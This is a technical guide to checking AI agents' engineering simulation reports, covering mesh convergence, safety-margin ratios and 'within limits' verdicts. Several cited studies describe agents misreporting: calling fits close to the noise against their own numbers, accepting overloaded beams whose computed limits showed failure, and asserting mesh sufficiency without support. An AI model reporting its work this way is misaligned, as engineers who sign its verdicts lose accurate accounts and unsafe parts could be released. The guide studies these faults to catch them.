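The 27% isn't reliable either. As p approaches zero, so does r^p − 1, and the estimated error grows without limit. Weinmeister and Sanjaya give 0.5 to 2 as the generally accepted range of p for a second-order solver, and the bracket's p is just below that range. Other published rules give very different bands for the same three stresses. *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018), written for the Turbulence Modeling Resource (TMR), a website of reference flows, caps the band at 1.25 times the largest difference between any two meshes when p is below 0.95, which gives 24%.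 The stricter rule in Phillips and Roy replaces p with 0.5 and uses the factor of 3, which gives 59%. An honest report would say that the peak stress was about 210 MPa on the finest mesh and still rising, and that the mesh study does not establish a limit. Whether the bracket passes depends on how much further the stress would rise on finer meshes.

A fourth mesh would help, because V&V 20, as summarized by Weinmeister and Sanjaya, notes that at least four are needed to show that the order is constant. If the bracket keeps its order of 0.46, halving the element size again should give a peak of about 225 MPa. A much lower value would mean the stress is settling faster than the first three meshes indicated. A value above 230 MPa would mean the steps between meshes are growing, which is a sign of a singularity.

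With four or more meshes, an engineer can fit a curve to all the results instead of calculating one from only three. *A procedure for the estimation of the numerical uncertainty of CFD calculations* (Eça and Hoekstra, 2014) fits four types of error formula by least squares and chooses between them by how much the results scatter about each fit. Fitting all the results is useful when they are noisy, because a single odd value has less influence.

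### Why the stress at a sharp corner never converges

In the usual equations for elastic solids, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner has no finite peak. Near a right-angled inner corner, it grows roughly as d^(−0.46), where d is the distance from the corner. The solver evaluates the stress at points inside the elements, and those points move closer to the corner as the elements shrink. Halving the element size therefore raises the computed peak by about 37%. A peak of 100 MPa on the first mesh becomes 137, then 188, then 258 MPa, and keeps rising with further refinement.

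The steps in this sequence grow from 37 to 51 to 70 MPa, so the formula for p gives a negative order, about −0.46. But the version in the Journal of Fluids Engineering takes the absolute value of the logarithm, so it returns +0.46, the same as for the bracket. TMR's procedure leaves out the absolute value so that a diverging result shows up as a negative order. An agent's script may use either version, so checking the steps themselves is safer. The bracket's steps shrink, which suggests a finite peak, perhaps at a small fillet that the mesh barely resolves.

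The infinite stress comes from the idealised shape and material, since real corners have some radius and real metal yields. Refining the mesh at a sharp corner only raises the computed stress. The engineer can instead model the actual fillet with several elements around its curve, or use the stress at a fixed distance from the corner.

The number of digits has to be decided separately for each quantity, because a run with one unusable result may still have usable ones. When Wilke's agents refined their mesh from 35,591 to 171,504 nodes, the peak stress at the screw hole rose from 1166 to 1651 MPa, while the deflection only fell from 11.06 to 10.77 mm. Two meshes aren't enough to determine the order of convergence, so the usual practice is to assume the theoretical order and use a safety factor of 3. With an order of 2 and the refinement ratio r estimated from the node counts, the deflection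 is roughly 10.8 ± 0.5 mm, while the peak stress has no meaningful digits.

Values at a single point are generally harder to determine precisely than totals such as drag. In one of the journal's examples, a turbulent flow over a step, the observed order ranges from 0.012 to 8.47 along one velocity profile. At a fifth of the points, the velocity rose with one grid refinement and fell with the other.

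### Orders that are too high

A high order should raise more suspicion than a low one because it makes the error band look small. Weinmeister and Sanjaya give an invented example in which the pressure loss across a valve is 10, 12 and 13.2 kPa on three meshes with r = 1.3. The order is 1.95 and the band on the finest mesh is ±2.25 kPa. Changing the middle value to 12.2 raises the order to 3 and shrinks the band to about ±1.04 kPa. A second-order solver can't converge that fast, so a small irregularity in one run has halved the apparent error. They argue that this can go unnoticed under V&V 20 because the standard allows an engineer to stop at three meshes if the estimated error is small compared with the other errors.

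The same thing happens in published work. *Assessment of wind energy potential of buildings by CFD simulation* (2026) reports wind speeds of 16.2, 17.0 and 17.2 m/s between two towers on meshes of 3, 6 and 12 million cells. Doubling the number of cells in three dimensions shortens their sides by a factor of only 1.26, so the order p is 6. The paper nonetheless concludes that the medium mesh is in the asymptotic range, meaning fine enough for the error to follow the simple power law. Rounding also affects p. The last step is 0.2 m/s and each speed is rounded to 0.1 m/s, so the true step could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. An agent should calculate p from the unrounded values and round only the final result.

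Reports may also quote a check from the NPARC Alliance tutorial that is weaker than it looks. It divides the index for the coarser pair of meshes by r^p times the index for the finer pair, and a ratio near 1 is supposed to show that the meshes are in the asymptotic range. But p was calculated from the same three results, so the ratio reduces to f₁ / f₂. This is close to 1 whenever the last two results are close to each other, so the check adds nothing to comparing them directly. The ratio is 1.002 for the inlet, 0.989 for the car, and 1.09 for the bracket, whose stress is still rising steeply. The check can test for the asymptotic range only if p comes from somewhere else, such as the solver's theoretical order.

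### Mesh studies that agents run

Agents now run mesh studies themselves, and their conclusions can be too strong. Somasekharan and colleagues present a research paper that their system wrote about flow over a series of hills. The agent compared three meshes and concluded that the middle one, with 44,749 cells, was sufficient. Its limit was a 5% change between meshes, and the largest change between the last two was 2.47%, in the peak friction stress on the wall.

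But the system had changed the cell counts by only 5 to 10%, which makes the refinement ratio r about 1.07. The journal recommends at least 1.3 and the NPARC tutorial at least 1.1, with a warning that a ratio close to 1 makes the difference between results artificially small. At r = 1.07, even second-order convergence would leave an error about seven times the last change, or about 17% for the peak friction stress. The average friction coefficient rose from 0.005427 to 0.005482 and then fell to 0.005457, so the three-mesh formula gives no order for it. TMR's procedure would list its error as not available, but the agent still reported four digits.

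*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) reports a similar unsupported conclusion from an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The agent was asked whether the result for a supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. It refined the mesh, both solutions passed their numerical checks, and it proposed to accept the result. But nobody had set a limit on how much the answer could change, so passing the checks didn't show whether the result depended on the mesh. Fixed code in the system rejected the proposal and returned "inconclusive". An engineer can avoid this by stating in the request which quantity matters, how large the refinement ratio must be and what error is tolerable.

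### Averages of unsteady flow

In an unsteady flow the drag fluctuates, and the report usually gives a time average. An average over a limited time has a sampling error, which no mesh study will reveal. The standard error of the mean is

s × √(2 T_int / T)

where s is the standard deviation of the signal, T is the length of the averaging period and T_int is the integral time scale, roughly how long a fluctuation lasts before the signal "forgets" it. The values within one fluctuation largely repeat each other, so the record contains only about T / (2 T_int) independent samples.

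For example, a drag coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.020 and an integral time scale of 0.05 s, averaged over 5 s, has a standard error of 0.020 × √(0.1 / 5) = 0.0028. The 95% band is about twice that, ±0.006. If the solver saved a value every 0.0005 s, the history has 10,000 rows. An agent that applied the textbook formula for independent samples, s / √N, to those rows would get 0.0002, which is 14 times too small because the record contains only about 50 independent samples. Reducing the standard error to 0.0003, enough to begin judging a 0.4% improvement, would take a run about 90 times as long.

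The formula needs a record much longer than T_int, and it works badly for flows that shed vortices at regular intervals. For those flows, it is better to average over a whole number of cycles and check how much the average varies between groups of cycles.

It also assumes that the flow has finished developing, which the average alone can't show. Oza and colleagues simulated turbulent flow past a cube and found that the mean drag had settled while the swings in the sideways force were still growing. The standard error of the drag would have looked reassuring even though the flow was still changing. To catch this, the engineer can split the force history into several equal stretches and compare the mean and the size of the swings across them, for the sideways forces as well as the drag.

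## Recomputing the safety margin

The bracket report gives "a 30% safety margin". Recomputing the percentage takes a minute, since it needs only the stress and the strength. Working out what the agent meant takes longer, because engineers use "margin" for several ratios that give different numbers for the same stress. The calculations below assume the peak stress of 212.4 MPa is correct, although the stress was still rising on the finest mesh.

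### Factor, utilisation, headroom and margin

Let σ be the computed stress and S the strength it is compared with, here the yield strength.

- Factor of safety = S / σ
- Possible rise = S / σ − 1
- Utilisation = σ / S
- Headroom = 1 − σ / S

For the bracket, the safety factor is 276 / 212.4 = 1.30, so the stress could rise 30% before the metal yields. The utilisation is 212.4 / 276, or 77%, which leaves 23% headroom. Both percentages measure the same 63.6 MPa gap, the 30% as a share of the stress and the 23% as a share of the strength. The difference between them grows as the safety factor rises. A part stressed to half its yield strength has 50% headroom, but its stress could rise 100%.

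None of these ratios includes the factor of 1.5 that the design rules require. The margin of safety does:

margin of safety = S / (n × σ) − 1

where n is the required factor. For the bracket this is 276 / (1.5 × 212.4) − 1 = −0.13, and the minus sign means that the bracket does not meet the requirement.

| Quantity | Compared with yield (276 MPa) | Compared with yield / 1.5 (184 MPa) |
|---|---|---|
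| Strength or limit divided by stress | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Possible rise in stress | 30% | −13% |
| Utilisation | 77% | 115% |
| Headroom | 23% | −15% |

The same stress and strength can correctly be reported as "30%", "23%", "fails by 13%" or "15% over the limit". The agent correctly calculated a 30% margin of safety for a required factor of 1.0, but the bracket's rules require 1.5.

One purpose of the required factor, according to NASA, is to cover part-to-part variation that the analysis leaves out, so the factor isn't spare capacity. For example, analysts simplify the thickness of parts, so some parts within drawing tolerance have lower margins than the analysis shows.

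"Factor of safety" and "allowable" each have two meanings. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), a factor of safety is a required multiplier that the engineer applies to the load or stress. Many engineers also use the term for the result, S / σ, so "Factor of safety: 1.5" could mean that the part achieved 1.5 or only that the agent used 1.5 in the calculation. In NASA's margin formula, the allowable is the strength before division by the factor, but Wilke's agents used the word for the strength after division (133 MPa). An agent that puts 133 MPa into NASA's formula applies the factor twice.

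The formula in the NASA standard is also missing a pair of parentheses. It is printed as "Allowable Load / Limit Load*Factor of Safety", minus one. A person understands that the factor of safety belongs in the denominator, but a program divides by the limit load and then multiplies by the factor. A script that copies the formula as printed gives the bracket a margin of +0.95.

### Choices that change the answer

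The next table recalculates the bracket's margin of safety with one thing changed at a time. The alternative strengths and the section stress are invented.

| Change | Calculation | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 276 / (1.5 × 212.4) − 1 | −0.13 |
| Ultimate strength of 310 MPa instead of yield | 310 / (1.5 × 212.4) − 1 | −0.03 |
| Guaranteed minimum yield of 240 MPa | 240 / (1.5 × 212.4) − 1 | −0.25 |
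| Yield strength a fifth lower in a hot part | 221 / (1.5 × 212.4) − 1 | −0.31 |
| Required factor left out | 276 / 212.4 − 1 | +0.30 |
| Required factor applied twice | 276 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 212.4) − 1 | −0.42 |
| Section stress of 170 MPa instead of the peak | 276 / (1.5 × 170) − 1 | +0.08 |

#### Strength

Many rules require a margin on ultimate strength, the stress at which the material breaks, as well as on yield. For metal parts, NASA's minimum factor on ultimate strength is 1.4. Its minimum on yield is 1.0 if engineers test a separate copy of the structure to the ultimate load, and 1.25 if they test the article that will fly. With these factors, the bracket would have a yield margin of +0.30 or +0.04 and an ultimate margin of +0.04. It would meet NASA's minimum but fail its own rules, so a margin means little unless the report names the rule used to calculate it. NASA requires higher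 factors for crewed modules under internal pressure, 1.65 on yield and 2.0 on ultimate, and liquid-fuelled engines have a separate NASA standard (2025).

The material strength may be a typical value or a guaranteed minimum. Aerospace handbooks list "A-basis" values, which at least 99% of the material should exceed, and "B-basis" values, which at least 90% should exceed, both with 95% confidence. An agent that takes a single number from a general materials website will probably get a typical value. NASA lists this choice among the factors that determine a part's calculated strength. The value can also depend on thickness. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, analysed an aluminium wing spar with an A-basis yield strength of 469 MPa in its 18 mm thick flange and 462 MPa in its thinner web, although both are the same alloy.

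NASA also requires the comparison to be made at the expected operating temperature. When thermal stress opposes the stress from the load, NASA does not allow the safety factor to be applied to the thermal stress. If a load causes 160 MPa of tension and cooling reduces it by 30 MPa, the factored stress is 1.5 × 160 − 30 = 210 MPa. Multiplying the net 130 MPa by 1.5 would give 195 MPa, which is too low.

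#### Load

The limit load is the largest load expected in service. The ultimate load is the limit load times the factor of safety, which is 1.5 for most aircraft structure. The rule for airliners in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires this factor, but normally adds none when a loading condition is already specified as an ultimate load.

A factor is most easily omitted or counted twice here. If the 212.4 MPa came from a run at ultimate load, the bracket's margin would be +0.30, not −0.13. The stress field looks the same in both cases, so an engineer has to compare the load in the solver's input file with the specified limit load.

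Applying the safety factor to the stress instead of the load gives the same answer only if stress is proportional to load. In a slightly bent column whose limit load is half its buckling load, raising the load by 50% triples the bending stress, because the column bows further and the load acts with more leverage. An agent that simulates the limit load and multiplies the bending stress by 1.5 therefore gets half the true value. The US rotorcraft rule in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, applies the factor to the external loads unless applying it to the internal stresses is more conservative.

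Some rules add further factors. The European space standard (ECSS, 2019) has one factor for how well the mathematical model represents the structure and another for the maturity of the design. If a project set both at 1.1, the bracket's margin would fall from −0.13 to −0.28. US rules for small aircraft require a special factor for parts with uncertain or variable strength. Where several special factors apply, the engineer uses the highest instead of multiplying them together (eCFR).

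#### Stress

Engineers usually judge brittle materials by the largest principal stress instead of the von Mises stress. Using the wrong one can change whether a part passes. The earlier example with principal stresses of 150, 0 and −60 MPa has a von Mises stress of 187 MPa. The margin against the bracket's limit of 184 MPa is −0.02 using the von Mises stress and +0.23 using the largest principal stress.

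The margin often depends more on where the stress is taken and how it is averaged. Tan obtained three stress values for the spar's flange at the same ultimate load: 340.2 MPa at the point of highest stress, 246.5 MPa with the area near the clamped root excluded, and 171.3 MPa from beam theory. The corresponding yield margins are +0.38, +0.90 and +1.74.

Pressure-vessel codes have a formal procedure for this choice, called linearisation. The engineer splits the stress through the wall into a uniform part, a bending part and a remaining local peak. The uniform and bending parts have to meet the static limits, and the peak counts only towards fatigue.

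For Wilke's redesigned bracket, the choice of stress determines whether the margin is positive or negative. The agents' table lists 156.6 MPa, a local stress at the inside of the bend, which gives a margin of −0.15 against the 133 MPa limit. The bending formula that the agents used for the original bracket gives 120 MPa for the thicker redesign, and a margin of +0.11. Either stress could be defensible for a ductile steel bracket under a steady load, but the report needs to be clear about which one the limit applies to.

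#### Failure modes

A part with a good stress margin can still fail in another way, such as buckling. For example, an aluminium strut 1 m long and 20 mm square, with hinged ends and a compressive stress of 20 MPa, has a factor of safety on yield of 13.8. But it buckles at about 23 MPa, so its factor on buckling is only 1.15. NASA requires buckling checks at ultimate load, and with a factor of 1.4 the strut's buckling margin is −0.18.

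Fatigue calculations usually apply the safety factor to the part's life. NASA uses a factor of 4, so a part that has to survive 10,000 load cycles must have a calculated life of at least 40,000. If life falls with the fifth power of stress and the actual stress is 32% higher than calculated, a part with a calculated life of 40,000 cycles will last only about 10,000, which leaves no margin.

Stiffness can also limit the safe load. Wilke's agents gave the original bracket a maximum safe load of 46 N, the load at which its tip sinks by the permitted 2.5 mm. Strength alone would have allowed 56 N. Both numbers assume that the load is spread along the arm. With the load at the tip, the agents' run gives a deflection of 33.75 mm at 200 N. Scaling that to the 2.5 mm limit gives a maximum load of 15 N. According to *Stressing Structure*, a Kitplanes article for aircraft builders, each margin applies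 to one load condition, one location and one mode of failure. A single "safety margin" for a whole part should therefore be the lowest of many, and it should be reported with the case that produced it.

### Evidence from language models

Most of these mistakes are familiar from human analysts. There is little direct evidence of agents repeating them in stress reports, and nobody seems to have counted how often they do.

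Wilke's agents wrote one of the few reports that a reader can check in detail, but they mix different ratios. They describe the original bracket as 261% over the allowable and also give it a factor of safety of 0.42. The first figure compares 480 MPa with 133 MPa, and the second compares 200 MPa with 480 MPa. Both are right apart from rounding, but neither is the margin of safety, which is −0.72. The agents' table gives the redesign a factor of 1.28. Someone who knows only that a factor should be above 1 would take that as a pass, but the requirement was 1.5.

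The same table has a wrong limit. For the pressure of the screws on the holes, the agents calculated 2.5 × 340 × 2.5 / 1.5 = 1417 and labelled it MPa. The second 2.5 is the plate thickness in millimetres, so the result is actually a force per millimetre of width. Without the thickness, the limit is 567 MPa. The calculated stress was 5.4 MPa, so the check passes easily with either limit, but the same error would make the limit for the 5 mm plate five times too high and could let an overloaded joint pass. Wilke published the results uncorrected and deliberately left readers to judge them.

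A larger experiment suggests that a model's choice of strength can depend on the answer it produces. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them loaded beyond collapse. When asked for the limit alone, each model had a median error of 0.014% or less.

Each beam had two sections of different strength that met at a middle support, where standard theory uses the weaker section. In 21 replies about overloaded beams, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash used the stronger section instead, which made most of the overloaded beams appear to be within their limit. For beams that were within their limit anyway, the models' answers matched the weaker section wherever the choice of section changed the answer. This suggests that the substitution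 was not an innocent misreading, even though the problem text did not state the rule.

When Yang and Wang added the rule to the text, Opus 5 stopped using the stronger section, though it still gave answers for 15 of 20 overloaded beams. This is a good reason to state the strength, the required factor and the load level in the request instead of letting the agent choose them. The evidence is limited because the models solved textbook-style problems without running a finite element program, and an automatic rule sorted the replies without a human check.

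Another option is to keep the model out of the calculation. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fixed code compares each result with its limit and returns the excess and a safety factor. When the model used this feedback to revise its designs, the share that met the building code rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. The evaluation covered the designs and not the accuracy of reported margins, but a model in this set-up cannot pick the wrong ratio. The fixed code returns a safety factor for every check, including deflection, so a report that copies one still has to state which check it came from.

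### Margins in flow simulations

CFD reports have the same problem, and often another, because the quantity of interest may not be proportional to the load. Suppose a wing flies at a lift coefficient of 1.2 and stalls at 1.6. It uses 75% of its maximum lift, so its headroom is 25%, and its lift could rise by 33%. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the aircraft is flying only 15% above its stall speed. Similarly, a small speed margin for Yang and Wang's disks is about twice as large when expressed as load. The wing's stall limit may also come from a simulation with its own error.

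A temperature margin should not be given as a percentage of degrees Celsius, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Take a component that reaches 85 °C in air at 25 °C and has a limit of 105 °C. It has warmed by 60 °C out of a permitted 80 °C, so its power could rise by about 33%, not the 24% obtained by dividing 105 by 85. In air at 40 °C, the same component reaches about 100 °C, which leaves a margin of 5 °C. The report should give the margin in degrees and the air temperature.

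Cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles in a liquid, begins roughly when the pressure falls to the vapour pressure. Suppose the lowest pressure in a pump is 95 kPa below atmospheric, or about 6 kPa absolute. Water at 20 °C has a vapour pressure of 2.3 kPa, so the margin is about 4 kPa. At 40 °C the vapour pressure is 7.4 kPa, and the same flow cavitates. Pump makers usually state a required inlet head instead, commonly defined as the inlet head at which cavitation has already cut the pump's output head by 3%. A pump can therefore have a positive margin on inlet head and still cavitate.

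### What a margin statement must contain

An engineer can recompute a margin only if the report gives:

- the name of the ratio, and its sign if it is a margin of safety;
- the computed value, with its component, location, load case and estimated error;
- the strength or other limit, with its type (yield or ultimate, typical or minimum), temperature and source;
- the required factor, the rule it comes from, and whether the agent applied it to the load, the stress or the strength;
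- the failure mode, and any relevant modes that the agent did not check.

For the bracket, the statement could read: "The margin of safety on yield is −0.13, with the required factor of 1.5 applied once, to the stress at limit load. The peak von Mises stress is 212 MPa on the finest mesh and still rising as the mesh is refined. The yield strength is 276 MPa. Buckling and fatigue were not checked." The agent would still have to add the location of the peak, the load case, the design rule, and the source, temperature and type of the yield strength value.

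## Testing a verdict such as "within limits"

The bracket report ends with the verdict "the bracket is within limits". Anyone who signs a verdict like this asserts that the list of criteria is complete and that the agent checked each criterion in every load case. They also assert that each result has converged and still meets its limit after allowing for its error.

A completed run is weak evidence for a verdict such as "within limits". *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design physical devices, mostly optical ones, and evaluated the submissions independently. On all 16 open-ended tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced a design that ran and satisfied the physical and fabrication constraints, but only two of the 16 designs reached at least 95% of every performance target.

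To test a verdict, an engineer can set the criteria against the load cases and fill in the margin and estimated error for each combination. Here is an invented example for a motor mount:

| Criterion | Load case 1 | Load case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +0.35, error 3%: met | +0.10, error 15%: not established |
| Buckling | +1.90, error 1%: met | No run: not established |
| Deflection | +0.20, error 1%: met | −0.05, error 1%: not met |

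An agent that ran only load case 1 could truthfully write "all criteria met", although the mount sags too far in load case 2. The verdict for the whole part has to be the worst one in the table, which is "not met". If the engineer stiffens the mount enough to fix the deflection, the verdict becomes "not established" and stays that way until someone runs the missing buckling case and reduces the error in the yield result.

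### The third outcome

The table uses three outcomes:

- **Met**: the result has converged, and it satisfies the limit even at the unfavourable end of its error band.
- **Not met**: the result violates the limit even at the favourable end of its error band.
- **Not established**: the result is missing, has not converged, or has an error band that crosses the limit.

For stress, a positive margin of safety equals the largest relative error the result can have without changing the verdict, so a margin of +0.10 supports a pass if the error is below 10%.

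The bracket's required safety factor of 1.5 sets a stress limit of 184 MPa. The peak stress already exceeded this limit on the medium mesh and was still rising as the mesh was refined. If the limit applies to this peak, the bracket does not meet the criterion.

Now suppose the rules required a factor of only 1.2, which raises the limit to 230 MPa. On the fine mesh the margin of safety is +0.08, nominally a pass, but the estimated mesh error is 27%. At the upper end of that error range, the stress is 270 MPa and the margin is −0.15, so the fine-mesh result doesn't justify reporting a pass.

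The results don't establish a fail either, because the stress is below the 230 MPa limit on all three meshes. If the trend continues, the peak will stay within the limit on the next mesh and exceed it on the one after, at 234 MPa. The other published error rules also give a verdict of "not established".

If the agent can only report pass or fail, it has to mislabel this result. A fail could lead the engineer to thicken a bracket that is already strong enough, and a pass could lead to the release of one that is too weak. A verdict of "not established" leads instead to more analysis, such as a fourth mesh or a proper model of the fillet.

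The mesh error alone is larger here than the 20% that a required factor of 1.2 provides, which leaves nothing for the variation between parts. Some engineers would object that the factor exists to absorb errors like this one, and it may well cover part of the mesh error, depending on how the rule's writers chose it.

### Verdicts given without the results

The clearest measurement of unsupported verdicts comes from building design. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes structural changes to a building, such as an extra wall, and a physics program calculates the response to gravity, wind and earthquakes. The program returns a margin for each building-code limit, such as the limit on sideways drift between storeys, and accepts a design only if every margin is at least zero.

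The researchers then gave the decision to a language model and left the rest of the system unchanged. The model received the brief, the code limits and the design parameters, but no simulator output. Each version of the system attempted the same 60 buildings three times, for 180 attempts per version.

| Judge | Attempts accepted | Attempts that met the code | False acceptances, as a share of all acceptances |
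|---|---|---|---|
| Physics program | 77.78% | 77.78% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also proposed the designs | 49.44% | 20.56% | 58.43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model | 40.00% | 17.22% | 56.94% |

The first language-model judge accepted 89 designs, and 52 of them violated the code. The stronger judge accepted fewer designs but was wrong almost as often. Both judges' verdicts also guided the repairs, which made the designs worse. About 44% of the evaluations under the first judge went into misdirected repairs.

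The physics program's 0% was guaranteed, because the same program gave the verdicts and scored them. Its verdicts also covered only the criteria on its list. In the main experiment with the same language model, 91.3% of designs passed the program's checks. Jiang and colleagues then simulated each design's response to a recorded earthquake and to fluctuating wind, and checked the proportions of its beams. Only 35.6% of the designs passed all the checks.

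The researchers could not find a code limit for some checks, so they left those checks out of the score. That is reasonable in a benchmark. In a report that an engineer will sign, a required check without a limit should count as "not established". Otherwise, a part could pass because nobody looked up the limit.

The 58% rate applies to verdicts given without the data. An agent that has read the stress file may do much better, but the experiment did not measure how often agents misjudge results they have read.

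### Verdicts given with the results in hand

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) tested agents that did have the data. The agents had to build models of small physical systems, such as a battery-driven motor with a load, and fit them to recorded measurements. They worked in Modelica, a language for assembling such models from components, so the study involved no meshes. The task text gave the noise level of the measurements but not how close the fit had to be. The researchers accepted a model if its error was at most 1.41 times the noise.

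Nine language models produced 138 graded runs, of which 80 succeeded. In 39 of the others, the agent delivered a model that missed the threshold on the data it had used for fitting. The median error in these 39 runs was 3.6 times the noise, and dividing the error by the noise would have shown the agent that its model missed the threshold.

One of the 39 runs stopped before the agent finished. In the other 38, the agents reported the fit as follows:

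| What the agent reported | Runs |
|---|---|
| It named an error above the noise or a limitation of the model, and delivered the model anyway | 23 |
| It described the fit as close to the noise, although its own numbers put it above the threshold | 10 |
| It gave the numbers without judging them | 4 |
| It gave errors below the threshold, but a simulation of the delivered file exceeded it | 1 |

In ten of these reports, about a quarter, the verdict contradicted numbers in the same report. A reader could have caught every case by doing the division. The more common fault, in 23 reports, was to disclose the problem but deliver the model anyway, which is harmless only if the engineer reads past the headline.

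Stating the threshold in the task improved both the results and the reports. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of model and task that had often gone wrong. With the original task text, all nine new runs missed the threshold, yet four of the reports described the fit as close to the noise. When the text included the threshold, the agents compared their errors with it in 23 of 24 runs and never described a fit as close when its error exceeded the threshold. Thirteen of the 24 runs met the threshold. Because the researchers chose cases where the agents were failing, the size of the improvement may not carry over to other work, but the result is a further reason to state every limit and tolerance in the request.

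### Designs beyond a known limit

An agent can also calculate a limit correctly and then ignore it, as some models did in Yang and Wang's experiment on steel beams and spinning disks. Each problem stated a load or speed, and two independent solvers calculated the load at which the beam collapses or the speed at which the disk bursts. Above that load or speed, at least one of the requested quantities has no valid value, so the right response is "cannot solve". The models also had to calculate some of the limits in separate questions.

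These are the results for seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Limits calculated accurately enough (of 10) | Overloaded beams rejected (of 20) | Overspeeding disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems wrongly rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
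| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The best models made no mistakes on this test. The three lowest-scoring models calculated the limits almost perfectly but still accepted most of the overloaded beams, including some carrying 10 to 30% more than their collapse load. GPT-6 Luna rejected most of the impossible problems, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid ones, so a rejection from it is only weak evidence that a problem is impossible.

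The bottom three models accepted an impossible design in 74 answers. In 27 of these, all from the two Opus models, the reply described the violation or gave a limit below the stated load or speed, but still ended with the status "solved". A Python tool did not help Opus 5. In 22 of the 28 answers where it accepted an impossible design, its code had printed a limit below the stated value. An engineer who read only the status would have missed the contradiction.

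The form of the question made a large difference. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full set of answers with a single status, but it rejected all 40 when asked only whether the stated load or speed was reachable. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams when asked the same short question, and neither model rejected a valid design. A separate yes-or-no question about one criterion is therefore an easy and useful addition to any request for a verdict.

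Supplying the comparison worked nearly as well. When a reference sheet gave the limit and whether the load or speed was above or below it, the three models tested rejected at least 79 of 80 impossible cases. But GPT-6 Luna still rejected many valid disks. If a script has already compared the value with the limit, there is little reason to have a language model restate the result.

Each of these problems has a single exact limit. A stress report usually has many limits and an uncertain result for each, which could make the judgement harder. But stress reports rarely contain an impossible problem, and an agent may find it easier to report that a result exceeds its limit than that a problem is impossible.

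### Rules fixed before the run

Fixed code can assign all three outcomes. For each criterion and load case, the code would:

1. Return "not established" if the run did not finish, its forces do not balance, or the required value is missing.
2. Return "not established" if the value changed by more than a stated tolerance between the last two meshes.
3. Compare both ends of the error band with the limit, and return "met", "not met" or "not established".

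The building-code checker in the system by Luo and colleagues confirms before the analysis that the model has nodes, at least one support and the right loads. After the analysis, it checks the results against fixed limits. For example, a simply supported beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, which is 24 mm for a 6 m beam.

The system tries up to ten rounds of repairs. In about six of 440 runs, all on building frames, the final design still violated the design code. The system marked these designs as failed, kept the list of violations in the report and left the decision to the engineer.

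The checker does not allow for numerical error. Results from its simple beam and frame models agreed with reference solutions to within 1 to 3%, so this matters little unless a result is very close to its limit. But on a solid mesh with a rising peak, the same comparison would pass the bracket at a factor of 1.2.

Tan added the missing convergence test in an analysis of an aluminium wing spar. Before the run, Tan fixed the criteria, how each stress would be extracted, and the maximum change allowed between the medium and fine meshes. This maximum was 5% for stress and 1% for displacement and buckling. A criterion could pass only if its result had converged and met its limit. A language model wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry, and ordinary scripts meshed it, extracted the results and evaluated them.

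| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change, relative to the fine mesh | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress (MPa) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | 5% |
| Stiffener stress (MPa) | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | 5% |
| Web stress (MPa) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | 5% |

The flange had the highest ratio of stress to yield strength, 0.53, so every part of the spar seemed to have plenty of spare strength. But the evaluator returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, and Tan recorded them as needing engineering judgement. Buckling passed. The smallest buckling factor was 4.83 against a required 1.5, and it changed by only about 0.1% between the two meshes.

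The flange shows why a low ratio can mislead. Its stress rose by 35% when the analyst roughly halved the element size. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass the yield strength of 469 MPa after three more halvings. The ratio of 0.53 therefore depends on where the analyst stopped refining the mesh.

Tan had expected a false peak at the clamped root and excluded that region in advance. The highest remaining stress was at the tip, in the corner where the model applies the load, which the rule did not cover. After recording the verdicts, Tan found that the stress in the flange away from both ends had changed by only 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa. This suggests that the main part of the flange is sound, but Tan did not change the verdict. An analyst who can choose the excluded region after seeing the results can remove almost any inconvenient peak. A better rule for the tip would have to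 apply to a new run.

The case covers one spar, analysed once, and Tan both wrote the rules and made the final judgements. It shows that such rules can work in a real analysis, but not how often they catch bad verdicts or delay good ones. The buckling pass applies only to an idealised spar with perfect geometry and no sideways support along its length.

### The cost of undecided results

Strict rules may leave too much undecided. For Tan's spar, two of the seven criteria that needed a decision passed and five went to human judgement, although one of the five was a comparison Tan had decided in advance to refer to a person. An engineer who receives mostly undecided results may start to approve them without much thought, and the third outcome would then offer no protection.

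Some of these results were undecided because each stress criterion covered the whole spar, so the web, which had converged, got the same verdict as the flange and stiffener. With separate verdicts, the web would have passed. The tolerance was also fixed at 5%, regardless of the margin. The stiffener's stress rose by 20% at the last refinement, but at that rate it would take about eight more halvings of the element size to reach its yield strength, compared with three for the flange. An engineer could reasonably accept the stiffener and investigate the flange. Tying the permitted error to the margin would separate these two cases automatically, except at a perfectly sharp corner, where the stress never converges.

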